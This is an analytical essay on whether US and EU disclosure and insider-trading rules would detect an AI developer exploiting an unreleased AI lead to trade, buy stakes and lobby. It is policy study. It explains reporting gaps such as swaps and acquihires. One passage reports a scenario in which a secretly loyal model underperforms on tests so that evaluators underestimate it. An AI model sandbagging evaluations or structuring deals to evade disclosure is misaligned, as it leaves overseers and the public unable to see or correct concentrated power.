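# Would securities, lobbying and merger disclosure rules notice a company exploiting an unreleased AI lead?

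## How an unreleased AI lead could become power, and which rules it would meet

An unreleased AI lead is an advantage in AI capability that a developer uses internally and has not released or described to outsiders. A developer with such a lead could use its best system to trade on financial markets, buy stakes in other companies or acquire them outright, and influence officials and elections. United States law already requires brokers, investors, companies, lobbyists and campaigns to report much of this activity, for reasons unrelated to AI. Whether readers of those reports would realise that a hidden AI system was behind the activity depends on what each rule requires people to report, who sees it and how soon.

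An unreleased AI lead gives the developer two advantages. It can do work that others cannot, such as studying the accounts of every listed company overnight. It can also see roughly what AI will do next year, and therefore which businesses are about to lose their customers. A developer that publishes a full description of its system loses most of this foresight but keeps the ability to do the work.

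Developers have held models back for years. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, use the term "internal deployment" for making a system available only within the organisation that built it. They note that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it, and that it finished Voice Engine, a speech system, in late 2022 but didn't open it to the public until early 2024. They expect the practice to grow because a system that can do the work of AI researchers may earn its owner more by speeding up research than by serving customers, and because keeping it off the market also keeps it away from rivals.

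More recent evidence suggests that the gap between companies' internal and released models is widening. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", an internal system that its staff used heavily for coding and data generation and that it had no plans to release (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*). The company described it as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", its top model at the time (quoted by the blogger thezvi, 2026, in *Anthropic Risk Report*). By late November, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI had told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that both companies hold models far more powerful than anything they sell, and that some colleagues want to reserve future models for internal use. Mills does not name these people, but one result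 is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years.

Mills's sources gave safety as the reason for holding models back, but Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory models it routinely trains without intending to release. A developer that withholds a model out of caution or routine gets the same lead over everyone else as one that withholds it for profit. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company's responsibility covers "how we use models ourselves, not only what we release". Neither Mills nor Axios reported that any developer had traded, bought stakes or lobbied on the basis of an unreleased model, so the concern is about what a developer could do.

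### From a lead to power

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. They count unequal access to the best models among the main ways AI could give an actor such power, whether the gap opens suddenly or grows gradually as one laboratory's advantage compounds. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which only a handful of executives can use systems that are better than top human experts. Such systems could be used to earn trillions of dollars, plan political strategy, produce propaganda and look for weak points in constitutional safeguards. Forethought is mostly concerned with hacking and military force, which fall under criminal law and military command, while filing rules apply to less conspicuous routes to power.

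Trading is the simplest route, since a developer can profit from better forecasts without having a product or customers. It can use the money to buy shares in other companies and vote on who sits on their boards. With a large enough stake, it can steer a chip supplier or an electricity producer without owning all of it. Buying a whole firm also gives the developer control of its staff, data and contracts. An acquihire, in which the developer hires a firm's key people and often licenses its technology, can achieve much of the same result without buying the firm. Influence over government protects all of this. A developer can pay lobbyists, fund candidates or buy advertising, and it can use its AI to draft bills or tailor arguments to each legislator.

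Stix and colleagues argue that progress inside a company may leave almost no trace outside it. But unlike research, each of these four uses needs somebody outside the company, such as a broker to carry out the order, a shareholder willing to sell or an official to persuade. Reporting rules apply to those contacts.

### The financial terms

A listed company is one whose shares anyone can buy on a stock exchange, and in return it must regularly publish its accounts and main risks. A privately held company sells shares to a limited circle of investors and has to disclose far less to the public. Leading AI developers now include both kinds. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026, raising $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026) called it the first major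 AI laboratory to become publicly traded. OpenAI remains private. Its president, Greg Brockman, expected it to be ready for a listing in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026), and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) put the expected date in the first half of that year.

If a developer knows that its next model will do the work of some software firm's main product, the obvious trade is to short that firm's shares. A short sale is a bet that a share's price will fall. The seller borrows shares, sells them, and buys them back later to return to the lender. Someone who borrows and sells 1,000 shares at $50 collects $50,000. If the price drops to $30, buying them back costs $30,000 and leaves a gain of $20,000, less fees. If the price climbs to $80 instead, the seller loses $30,000.

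Derivatives are contracts whose value follows the price of something else. An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price until a set date, so a small payment can control a large position. A cash-settled swap pays the gain or loss on a share without transferring the share. If a developer and a bank agree a swap on 1,000 shares at $50 and the price rises to $70, the bank pays the developer $20,000. If the price falls to $30 instead, the developer pays the bank $20,000. The developer gets the financial result of owning the shares without appearing on the company's list of shareholders. Lawyers call the person who controls or profits from an asset its beneficial owner, whoever's name is on it, and much of the difficulty in reporting rules is deciding when a contract like this makes someone a beneficial owner.

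Nearly every rule has a reporting threshold and a reporting lag. The threshold is the size or share above which someone must report a transaction, holding or expense. The lag is the time between an activity and the date its report is due. For example, if a rule required a report within 30 days of any purchase above $1 million, a buyer who made three separate purchases of $900,000 would report nothing, unless the rule added them together. A buyer who spent $5 million could wait 30 days to report it and keep buying in the meantime. Legislators set thresholds to limit the paperwork for small investors, small donors and officials. They allow lags because people need time to prepare an accurate filing, and sometimes because early publication would let other traders exploit an investor's plans.

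### The regimes

The table lists the main American regimes. The European Union and the United Kingdom have counterparts to most of them, with different thresholds, and the disclosures sometimes go to different readers.

| Regime | Who files | Who may read it | Wrong that lawmakers or regulators wanted to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance | Brokers and exchanges, for orders and trades in listed shares and options | Regulators only | Manipulation of prices and disorderly markets |
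| Insider-trading law | Nobody, in general; directors, senior officers and the largest shareholders report trades in their own company's shares | The public, for those reports | Trading on confidential information in breach of a duty |
| Holdings reports | Investors with large stakes in listed companies, and large investment managers | The public | Secret accumulation of control over a company |
| Issuer disclosure | Listed companies | The public | Selling shares on false or missing information |
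| Premerger notification | Buyer and target in large acquisitions | The two federal antitrust agencies, in confidence | Anticompetitive mergers that close before anyone can challenge them |
| Lobbying register | Lobbying firms, and organisations that employ their own lobbyists | The public | Hidden paid pressure on legislators and officials |
| Foreign-agent register | People and firms in the US who do political or publicity work for foreign interests | The public | Covert foreign propaganda and influence |
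| Campaign-finance reports | Candidates, parties, political committees and others who spend on elections | The public | Secret money that buys favours from politicians |

Most of these regimes followed a particular scandal or failure. On May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and regulators needed months to work out who had traded what. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American securities markets, then ordered the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders and trades in listed shares and options. Analysts search such data for known patterns, such as a burst of fake orders or a purchase just before a takeover announcement, but a trader who is simply very good at forecasting produces neither of these.

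Insider-trading law is more a prohibition than a reporting system. It concerns trading on material nonpublic information, which is information the public doesn't have and a reasonable investor would consider important. Traders don't report their own illegal trades, so investigators have to find them in surveillance data or learn of them from tips. Issuer disclosure rules, by contrast, require a company to publish what investors need. Congress created that duty after the crash of 1929 to protect people who buy the company's shares. Competitors, suppliers and voters may read the same documents, but the rules decide what belongs in them by what matters to investors.

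Congress added a requirement to report large stakes in 1968, after a series of takeovers in which buyers had built up stakes before shareholders or managers knew. Before the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, the government often learned of a merger late and had to ask a court to break up a business that had already combined its factories and staff. The Act created premerger notification, which requires the parties to a large deal to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice, then wait before closing. Officials assess whether the deal would weaken competition in some market, and they are not allowed to publish the filing.

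Among the political rules, the foreign-agent register dates from 1938, when Congress was responding to Nazi propaganda in the United States. It would normally apply to an American developer only if the developer worked for a foreign government or other foreign interest. The present lobbying register dates from 1995, when Congress replaced an older law that many lobbyists had been able to ignore. Campaign-finance reporting took its modern form in the 1970s, around the time of the Watergate scandal. It covers gifts to candidates and independent expenditures, meaning spending that urges a vote for or against a candidate without coordination with any campaign.

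Of these disclosure rules, only those for securities issuers depend heavily on whether the AI developer itself is listed. A private developer that buys a large stake in a listed company, hires lobbyists or pays for campaign advertising has the same reporting duties as a listed one. But Congress and the agencies did not design the required filings to record how capable a filer's AI is. Any sign of a lead would have to come from the pattern of activity or from a listed company's own account of its business.

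### Four steps of detection

Detection here means that someone records the activity, the record reaches an authority or the public, and a reader recognises what it means while there is still time to act.

A record can prevent damage only if someone reads it, recognizes the problem and acts in time. If a pipe bursts under the floor of an empty house, the water meter records the extra flow, but the water company may collect readings only once every three months or so. Someone at the company must then notice that the figure is odd, rule out causes such as a new tenant or a freshly filled swimming pool, and call the owner before the floor gives way. If nobody compares the reading with the previous one, the floor rots as it would have without a meter. The record may still be useful when the owner and the insurer argue about the date of the leak, as trading data may be in a prosecution, but by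 then the damage is done.

The meter also shows why recognition is usually the hard step. The company installed it to charge for water, so the people who handle its readings are thinking about bills. Similarly, an antitrust lawyer who learns that an AI developer wants to buy a turbine manufacturer will ask whether the two compete, and may reasonably conclude that the developer needs electricity without noticing the AI lead behind the purchase. Officials can sometimes challenge a harmful merger on ordinary grounds without knowing how the buyer chose its target. But knowing about each transaction is not enough when each looks harmless alone and only their common source makes the series worrying.

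Reporting lags that suit ordinary businesses may be long for a fast-moving AI developer. Stix and colleagues make a rough calculation from an estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year, so that a developer needs a third of the computing power to reach the same performance twelve months later. If an internal system raised that rate to ninefold, the developer would make a normal year's gain in six months, since the square root of nine is three. The figures are illustrative, and they measure research rather than trading or lobbying. On those assumptions, a company that reports a purchase three months afterward would by then have made half a year's progress at the old pace.

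## The case that the rules would notice, and the case that they would not

Existing rules might expose an unreleased AI lead because a developer must deal with outsiders when it trades, buys companies or lobbies. But the developer could do a lot before it needed an outsider, and that outsider might understand little about the lead.

### Why the rules might notice

Nobody appears to have made the full case that filings would expose a secret AI system. Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) make an argument about company disclosure in *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make one about how slowly institutions change in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. Neither piece argues that filings would expose such a system, so the case that combines them goes further than either source.

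Suppose a developer makes $2 billion by trading on what its best model can do. It uses the money to buy a large stake in a turbine manufacturer, signs a long contract for the manufacturer's output, and hires lobbyists to speed up permits for a power station. Its broker records every order, banks record the payments, the manufacturer's directors and auditors see the contract, and the lobbyists would normally have to register their client. None of them needs to know anything about AI to keep accurate records, and they have their own reasons to do so, such as getting paid and defending themselves if a deal goes wrong. To conceal all of this, the developer would have to persuade several of them to stay silent or falsify their books, at the risk of prosecution.

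Strauss and O'Reilly, who work on the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council, call American securities disclosure "one of the few proven, scalable checks on corporate behavior". Listed companies file annual and quarterly reports, and must also report certain important events when they occur. Once a company puts a private fact in a filing, auditors, banks, journalists and lawyers can check it. Strauss and O'Reilly would rather tie AI disclosure to AI's effects on a firm's operations, customers and earnings than to a model's level of capability. Their approach suits detecting the effects of using an unreleased system. Investors in most companies would care about a $2 billion trading profit whether it came from an AI system or a lucky bet, and a listed company would have to account for the money even if it kept the system secret.

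But the article does not show how often disclosure has revealed something that a company had a strong reason to hide. Strauss and O'Reilly base the word "proven" on the regime's record since the 1930s, which is a record with ordinary business facts. They are themselves unhappy with its reach over AI, and complain that listed companies disclose only platitudes. When they wrote, in October 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI were both private, and a 2012 law, the JOBS Act, had made it easier for such firms to raise enormous sums without public filings. Anthropic has since listed and come under the regime, while OpenAI remains outside it. Much of the article is a plan for closing these gaps, for instance by having the SEC specify which AI activities and risks a company must report.

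Kapoor and colleagues argue that society's slowness gives outsiders time. They regard AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations change more slowly and so set the pace of its effects. In their example from medicine, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Their argument builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which distinguishes the invention of AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products, each with its own speed limit. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, also by Narayanan and Kapoor, adds that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, so the system cannot remove them by improving its own design.

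The same reasoning applies to the pursuit of power, although Kapoor and colleagues do not make that argument. An AI system might draft a bill in seconds, but a committee still has to hold hearings and a majority still has to vote. It might choose a takeover target overnight, but the target's shareholders need time to decide. Power stations also take years to build. If those steps stay slow, a reporting lag of a few months does less harm, because the change is still under way when somebody reads about it.

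Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works better for laws and mergers than for trading. They expect adoption by millions of people and firms to be slow, but a developer can trade with its own system through a brokerage account without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* goes further, disputing both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits apply to its progress.

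Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, a lead is worth less to a trader or a lobbyist than it seems. However, a developer doesn't need to be better at forecasting to short a software firm if it knows, and other traders don't, that its next model can already do that firm's work. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would keep any lead small, but the reports from inside Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026 suggest otherwise.

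These writers do not think present institutions are good enough, and Kapoor and colleagues want serious reforms. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) is a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and the team behind *AI 2027*, a forecast in which progress accelerates sharply once AI automates AI research. The two sides disagree about whether that will happen, but they agree that rapid capability gains made in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, and that the public should quickly receive information about the latest capabilities, safety incidents and test results. Reports of share purchases and lobbying fees contain none of that information. The writers whose work most supports the first view would therefore like disclosure about AI itself, whatever the existing rules record.

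### Why they might miss it

Outsiders have long followed AI progress through physical signs such as chip purchases and new data centres. Stix and colleagues argue that these signs could fail. If a company's AI finds better algorithms, the company gets more capable systems from machines it already owns, and those systems can then look for further improvements. Stix and colleagues think even a very rapid series of gains might give outsiders no warning, which would let the company, or a small group within it, use the gains for its own benefit.

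They also note that corporate wrongdoing usually takes many people, who write emails, keep notes and sometimes refuse to go along. In one of their scenarios, an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted use of their company's next system. They may begin with harmless tasks and drift into pursuing personal aims. The system writes persuasive material, looks for psychological weaknesses to exploit and plans complicated schemes, work that would otherwise need a staff. Investigators would therefore find fewer witnesses and documents.

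Speed makes this worse, since a company that relies on AI could make decisions faster than officials can monitor or investigate them, and governments tend to rewrite rules only after a problem has appeared. Stix and colleagues also suggest that a few such companies could outcompete human businesses in almost any sector they entered. Disclosure rules are especially likely to miss this route to power, because a company that grows by winning customers from its rivals doesn't need to acquire those rivals or lobby to make sales. If it is listed, investors will see its revenue rise, but they have little reason to treat that as a warning.

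Forethought also argues that few people may know what a leading AI system can do. It expects the number of leading projects to shrink as costs rise, as AI speeds up the research of whoever is ahead, and perhaps as governments merge projects for security reasons. Access may narrow within each project too. Companies have good reasons to keep employees away from a system that could design weapons or break into computers, but a chief executive may be able to demand an exemption. Once AI does the research, fewer researchers need access. Forethought also describes leaders instructing a secretly loyal model to underperform on tests so that outside evaluators would underestimate it. At the extreme, the only people who could connect a puzzling series of transactions with the system behind it would be the handful making them.

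For now the circle is much wider, as Mills's sources and Anthropic's disclosure of Model 2 show. But the sources spoke voluntarily, and Anthropic decided what to publish. Forethought noted in April 2025 that no rule then required developers to tell the public what their internal models could do. The issue was still under discussion in 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order on AI that included a 30-day review period. Hashim's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* quotes Dave Kasten, who called the period a "reasonable compromise" but thought the bigger question was how much the government would be able to see inside the developers.

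A company's influence could also weaken the officials and voters who are supposed to respond. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) examines how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI development. He expects AI companies to gain economic and political power, to lobby against restraint as they already lobby against regulation, and possibly to use their own systems to sway public opinion. He cites one documented case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics. The case shows that the tactic is real, but somebody traced the site to a likely sponsor, so it is a poor example of unnoticed influence. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes a more general danger, in which people lose the ability to understand what is happening because AI moves too fast, public information gets worse, or those seeking power deliberately obscure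 what they are doing.

Most of this is reasoning about scenarios, and its supporters disagree about how much weight to give the quietest one. Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?* considers a "silent" intelligence explosion, in which AI changes the world little until extremely advanced systems arrive. It does not find the arguments for focusing heavily on that path very compelling, partly because today's systems already seem close to able to power important changes. If AI is visibly transforming industries by the time a developer pulls ahead, officials and journalists will at least be watching for its effects.

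### Hidden capability and hidden use

Stix and colleagues give good reasons to think that a company could hide how capable its AI is, but those reasons don't show that it could hide what it does with the AI. Using AI instead of employees leaves fewer witnesses and documents inside the developer, but has much less effect on the records that other firms hold. When software replaces the traders who might have talked, the broker still receives each order and keeps its own copy. A developer that plans an acquisition without telling a single employee still has to tell the owners of the company it wants to buy.

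How much this helps depends on the activity. It is hard to buy shares in a listed company without leaving records in several places, but persuasion can involve almost nobody. A developer could have its system write thousands of articles and comments to change public opinion, and publish them through ordinary websites whose operators may not know who wrote them. If the developer pays a campaign or a lobbying firm instead, the payment leaves a record. The claim that AI removes the paper trail is therefore most convincing for work that a company can do alone, such as research, planning and some kinds of propaganda.

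The first view also has a weakness, since regulators cannot tell from a visible transaction what capability was behind it. Suppose a regulator looks for unusually long runs of well-timed purchases among 1,000 investors, one of whom relies on a hidden AI lead. If that investor is certain to produce such a run, and 5% of the others produce one through skill, luck or inside tips, the regulator will flag about 50 other investors along with the one it wants. Each flagged investor has about a 2% chance of being the right one.

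The name on the account changes these odds considerably. A regulator that knew one of the 51 accounts belonged to a leading AI developer would look there first. If the developer traded through a fund or a company with an unfamiliar name, the regulator would be back to 51 candidates. Rules that identify the beneficial owner may therefore do more to expose an AI lead than rules that record each trade in detail. But a name would not prove a lead, because AI developers buy chips, electricity and smaller companies for ordinary reasons, and one with no hidden lead may make exactly the same purchases as one that is far ahead.

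The answer also depends on what the rules are supposed to reveal. A reader of the filings may see that a company is gaining power without understanding why, and sometimes that is enough, as when antitrust officials challenge a merger on ordinary grounds. Kapoor and colleagues' faith in slow institutions supports the claim that someone would see this growing power fairly well, but it gives less support to the claim that someone would recognise an unreleased AI lead. To do that, the reader would have to connect several transactions and then infer something about a system that no filing describes.

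### Where the two views part

Market investigators look for offences. If they find a profitable trade and conclude that the trader broke no law, they have little reason to keep asking how the trader knew to make it. If the law allows a developer to trade on the strength of its own unreleased model, investigators could read complete and accurate records of its trades and still close the file. On the other hand, a developer that is acting lawfully has less reason to disguise itself, so its own name is more likely to appear on the account.

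Lawful conduct may still have to be reported, as buying a large stake in a listed company usually does. Strauss and O'Reilly's argument is strong where a rule requires the developer, or someone it deals with, to report, but it has no force where a private developer earns money from ordinary customers, because no rule requires that developer to tell the public how it earned the money.

Even where a report is due, the developer may be able to avoid reporting by getting the same result another way, such as through a cash-settled swap or an acquihire. Good lawyers already find such alternatives. An AI system that could find the weak points in constitutional safeguards, as Forethought expects, could presumably also test thousands of deal structures to find the one that discloses least under the filing rules. Counterparties limit how far this can go. A bank that sells a swap keeps a record of it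 and may buy the underlying shares to protect itself, so avoiding one report can leave evidence in another firm's books. Regulators' access to that evidence varies by regime.

Reports also have to arrive in time for governments to act on them. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Stix and colleagues' example uses the low estimate. At the high estimate, a developer would achieve a threefold improvement in a little over three months, which is about the interval between quarterly reports. Barnett also warns that there may be no clear sign before governments lose the option to act. But he classes the influence of AI companies as reversible, whereas he thinks developing a catastrophically dangerous model would be almost impossible to undo. On his assessment, a late report about lobbying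 could still help a legislature that wanted to curb it.

Officials also have to understand the reports they receive. Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* authors agree that governments need more technical expertise to follow what AI developers are doing. An official with that expertise might see that a developer has bet against a group of software firms and ask what its next model can do.

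## When trading on one's own unreleased AI is legal

A developer that trades on its own unreleased AI plans usually doesn't violate American insider-trading law. The offence requires a breach of trust, and a company that profits from its own secret normally hasn't breached anyone's trust. The European Union and the United Kingdom base their rules on the information itself rather than on a breach of trust, so the same trade is riskier there.

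### The American duty

The SEC and the courts developed the offence of insider trading from Rule 10b-5, which bans fraud in buying or selling securities but doesn't mention insider trading. According to Michael, Griswold and colleagues in *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information*, the government must prove that someone bought or sold securities on the basis of material nonpublic information, in breach of a duty of trust or confidence, and with scienter, meaning an intent to deceive. The duty separates insider trading from good research, which also aims to find things other investors don't know.

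In its 1961 decision *Cady, Roberts*, the SEC held that an insider who knows an important fact must either disclose it or not trade. Insiders owe this duty to their own shareholders. It applies to a listed AI developer trading its own shares, so the company could not quietly buy them back the week before announcing a breakthrough.

But the duty does not extend to strangers. Vincent Chiarella worked for a printer that prepared takeover documents. The documents concealed the names of the target companies, but he deduced them from the rest of the text, bought the targets' shares and made about $30,000. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1980 because he owed no duty to the people who sold to him. Manabat, in *Artificial Insider*, notes that the Court repeated three years later, in *Dirks v. SEC*, that people who trade in the same market owe each other no general duty.

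*United States v. O'Hagan* (1997) recognised a duty to the source of the information. O'Hagan was a partner in a law firm whose client was planning a takeover. He didn't work on the deal and owed no duty to the target's shareholders, but he secretly traded on confidential information that belonged to his firm and its client. Under the misappropriation theory, an outsider commits fraud if someone trusts him with information and he trades on it without telling them he plans to. The Court added that if he does tell them, he has not deceived them.

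Under *Dirks*, someone who trades on a tip is also liable if the insider breached a duty by giving it for personal benefit and the recipient knew or should have known of the breach. For example, if a manager at a software firm told an AI developer that the firm's sales were collapsing, in exchange for a job, both could be liable once the developer traded.

A stricter rule covers tender offers, which are public offers to buy shares directly from a company's shareholders, usually above the market price. After Chiarella's acquittal the SEC adopted Rule 14e-3, which applies once a bidder has taken substantial steps towards such an offer. From then on, nobody except the bidder may trade on material nonpublic information about the offer that they know, or should know, came from the bidder, the target or people working for either. The government doesn't have to prove any breach of duty, so a developer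 whose system processed a customer's bid documents could not trade on them even if it had never promised confidentiality. It could trade if its system had instead predicted the bid from public data, because the information would not have come from either company. The bidder's exemption also lets a developer planning its own offer buy some of the target's shares first, subject to the rules on large stakes.

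These insider-trading rules don't cover a company that trades other firms' shares based on its own plans, because it is not an insider of those firms, nobody entrusted it with the information, and nobody tipped it off.

Trading on superior analysis is safer still. Under what lawyers call the mosaic theory, analysts may combine public facts with nonpublic information that is immaterial on its own. An AI system that reads every listed company's accounts overnight does the same analysis faster. Axelrod and Engelmyer, in *Prosecuting Insider Trading in the AI Era*, caution that the defence works only if no single piece of information is both material and nonpublic. Several well-known defendants, including the hedge-fund manager Raj Rajaratnam, used this defence unsuccessfully.

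### Shadow trading

The SEC has stretched the misappropriation theory to cover shadow trading, which means using one company's secret to trade another company's shares. Matthew Panuwat was an executive at the drug company Medivation when he learned that Pfizer was about to buy it. The SEC alleged that within minutes he bought call options on Incyte, a comparable drug company (SEC notice, *Matthew Panuwat*). Call options gain value when a share price rises, and a high price for Medivation would suggest that similar companies were worth more too.

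A jury found Panuwat liable in April 2024. According to the law firm O'Melveny, the SEC had argued that he owed Medivation a duty on three grounds: an insider-trading policy that also covered other public companies, a confidentiality agreement, and the general duty of employees not to exploit their employer's secrets. The judge ordered him to pay $321,197.40. The law firm Freshfields says this was three times his profit, which would put the profit at about $107,000. The Department of Justice brought no criminal charges.

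Panuwat appealed. His main argument, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC's Novel 'Shadow Trading' Case Lacked Key Piece, Exec Says* (2025), is that Medivation's policy permitted the trades, so he had no duty to avoid them. Three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, heard the case on June 11, 2026. Akin's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026) reports that one judge called the SEC's reading of the policy a "stretch", while another suggested that the verdict might survive if there was any evidence that the two companies competed. Akin's lawyers thought a new trial was the most that Panuwat was likely to win. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

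If the SEC wins, the Ninth Circuit will be the first federal appeals court to accept the theory, according to The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider "Shadow" Theory of Insider Trading*. But the ruling would not apply to a developer that trades on its own model, because the developer would be using its own secret, whereas Panuwat used his employer's. The case matters more to the developer's employees, and to a developer that learns a customer's secret and trades shares of that customer's rival.

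### Inside information in the EU and the UK

The EU adopted its Market Abuse Regulation in 2014, and the UK kept its own version after leaving. Both prohibit anyone who possesses inside information from using it to trade, even if they have broken no duty to anybody. Poelzig and Dittrich (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and EU Insider Regulation*, explain that courts presume use from possession, so the trader must show that the information played no part. The EU regulation applies to shares that trade on European venues, wherever the trader is.

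Information must meet four conditions to count as inside information. It must be precise, meaning it concerns something that exists or can reasonably be expected, in enough detail to judge its possible effect on prices. It must not be public. It must relate, directly or indirectly, to an issuer of securities or to the securities themselves. It must be likely to move the price significantly if it became public, which regulators judge by asking whether a reasonable investor would use it in making investment decisions.

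Suppose a developer plans to launch a product in three weeks that does the same work as several software firms' products. The plan is precise and secret, and it could well move those firms' share prices. It is more debatable whether the plan relates to those firms, since it concerns the developer's own product. But the regulation covers indirect connections, and a plan to offer a company's customers a cheaper substitute seems to qualify. This reading may mean that every business with a new product has inside information about its competitors, but the regulation prohibits trading on that information, and most businesses never trade their competitors' shares.

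Under Article 9, a person who merely uses the knowledge of their own decision to trade is not, for that reason alone, using inside information. A fund that has decided to sell a large block of shares knows something secret and price-sensitive, because its own selling may push the price down. Without the exception, it could never carry out its decision. On its wording, the exception covers only a decision to buy or sell securities, not a decision to launch a product that will make those securities fall.

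The regulation treats research more generously. A recital, one of the explanatory statements at its head, protects conclusions drawn from publicly available data, even if the conclusions themselves are secret and valuable. Poelzig and Dittrich give the example of investors who use satellite pictures of supermarket car parks to forecast sales. They also quote the UK regulator's example of a train passenger who sees a factory on fire and tells his broker to sell the owner's shares. The passenger has used public information, because anyone could lawfully have seen the fire. Data counts as public if others could lawfully get it, even if hardly anyone could afford to process it, so using an AI system that is simply better at analysing public data breaks no rule. A developer's test results for an unreleased model are not public in this sense, because nobody outside the company could lawfully get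 them.

A developer that never intends to release its model may have a stronger legal position than one with a launch date. Its system's forecast that this kind of software will be worth much less in a few years is vague, so regulators would find it harder to call it precise. The European rules are therefore better suited to catching a trade made just before a launch than one based on the long-range forecasts that an unreleased AI lead makes possible.

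### A $200 million short sale

Suppose a developer sells short $200 million of software shares, then releases a product that lowers their price by 8%. It makes $16 million, less the cost of borrowing the shares.

In the United States this is probably legal, because the developer owes no duty to the software firms' shareholders and has used only its own secret. But lying about the product to push the shares down would be ordinary fraud. If the shares trade in Frankfurt or London, the regulator there would have a serious case that the launch plan was inside information about the software firms and that no exception applied. The developer's best reply would be that the plan was about its own business, but its lawyers could not be sure a court would agree.

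Now suppose the edge comes from a customer's confidential data. One of the software firms runs its sales records through the developer's system, under a contract that limits how the developer may use them, and the records show that revenue is collapsing. If the developer uses the records to short that firm's shares, it has misappropriated the information. The SEC could seek a penalty of up to three times the profit, or $48 million, and also ask a court to make the developer hand over the $16 million profit itself. Foley & Lardner's *Supreme Court Unanimously Upholds SEC Disgorgement Powers in Sripetch v. SEC* (2026) reports that the SEC no longer needs to prove that investors lost money to recover such gains. If the developer shorted the customer's rivals instead, the SEC would need the shadow-trading theory from *Panuwat*.

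The contract matters much less in Europe. If its terms let the developer use the records freely, the American case might fail, because the developer would not have breached any confidence. A European regulator could still have a case, because the developer would have traded while holding secret, price-sensitive facts about a listed company.

If the information came from a partner under a nondisclosure agreement, the legality of trading on it in the US would depend on the agreement's wording. Michael and colleagues warn that some agreements forbid using the information for any financial benefit, which would rule out trading in any company's shares. Others only require secrecy. Under an SEC rule, a promise of confidentiality is enough to create a duty, but in 2009 a federal judge in Texas dismissed the SEC's case against the investor Mark Cuban because a promise to keep a secret is not a promise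 not to trade on it. An appeals court revived the case without settling that point, and a jury later cleared Cuban. In Europe, the developer would face the same legal problem as with the customer's data.

An employee who trades privately is in a worse legal position than the company. An engineer who shorts $200,000 of the same shares makes $16,000 from a secret that her employer could lawfully have used. The secret belongs to the employer, so she misappropriates it by trading on it without the employer's knowledge. Her contract and the company's trading policy would probably settle whether she had a duty not to trade on it, as they may in *Panuwat*. She might instead bet on the launch through a prediction market, where people trade contracts on future events. Law360's *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach* discusses an insider-trading case against a Google employee that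 may clarify how far American commodities law applies to such trading abroad.

Under *O'Hagan*, the engineer has deceived nobody if her employer knew about her trade and approved it. The few people who control a developer could therefore perhaps authorise one another to trade on its secrets without breaking Rule 10b-5, although the developer's shareholders might sue them for taking a benefit that belonged to the company. The employer's consent is no defence under European law, because it does not make the information public.

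### What AI releases have done to share prices

A fall of 8% is realistic. On Friday, January 30, 2026, Anthropic released plug-ins that let its Claude Cowork agent automate legal, sales, marketing and data work. Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026) reported that by the following Tuesday investors were dumping shares in companies that sell such services. Thomson Reuters, which owns Reuters and the Westlaw legal database, fell nearly 18% that day. The British legal-data company RELX fell 14%, and LegalZoom fell almost 20%.

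Broader software indexes fell less. *Claude Cowork Plugins Trigger a SaaS Stock Selloff* puts the drop at 4% for the S&P Software & Services Index and 7% for JPMorgan's software index. A $200 million short position spread across the S&P software index would have made $8 million, while the same bet on Thomson Reuters alone would have made about $36 million. Semafor's *Software stock rout deepens as new Claude tool targets financial work* (2026) describes another fall two days later, in financial-services shares, after Anthropic released a model for financial work.

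Anthropic did not cause all of this. Thomson Reuters had already lost about 22% in 2025, and the advertising group Publicis, which also fell that Tuesday, had just published its results. Reuters did not report that Anthropic had traded on any of it.

Making serious money this way would take very large positions. The fall in the S&P index wiped out more than $285 billion, so a trader who captured less than 1% of that would have made $2 billion. But to make that much from a 4% fall, the trader would have needed to short about $50 billion of shares. Selling on that scale would push prices down before the trader had finished, and brokers would notice.

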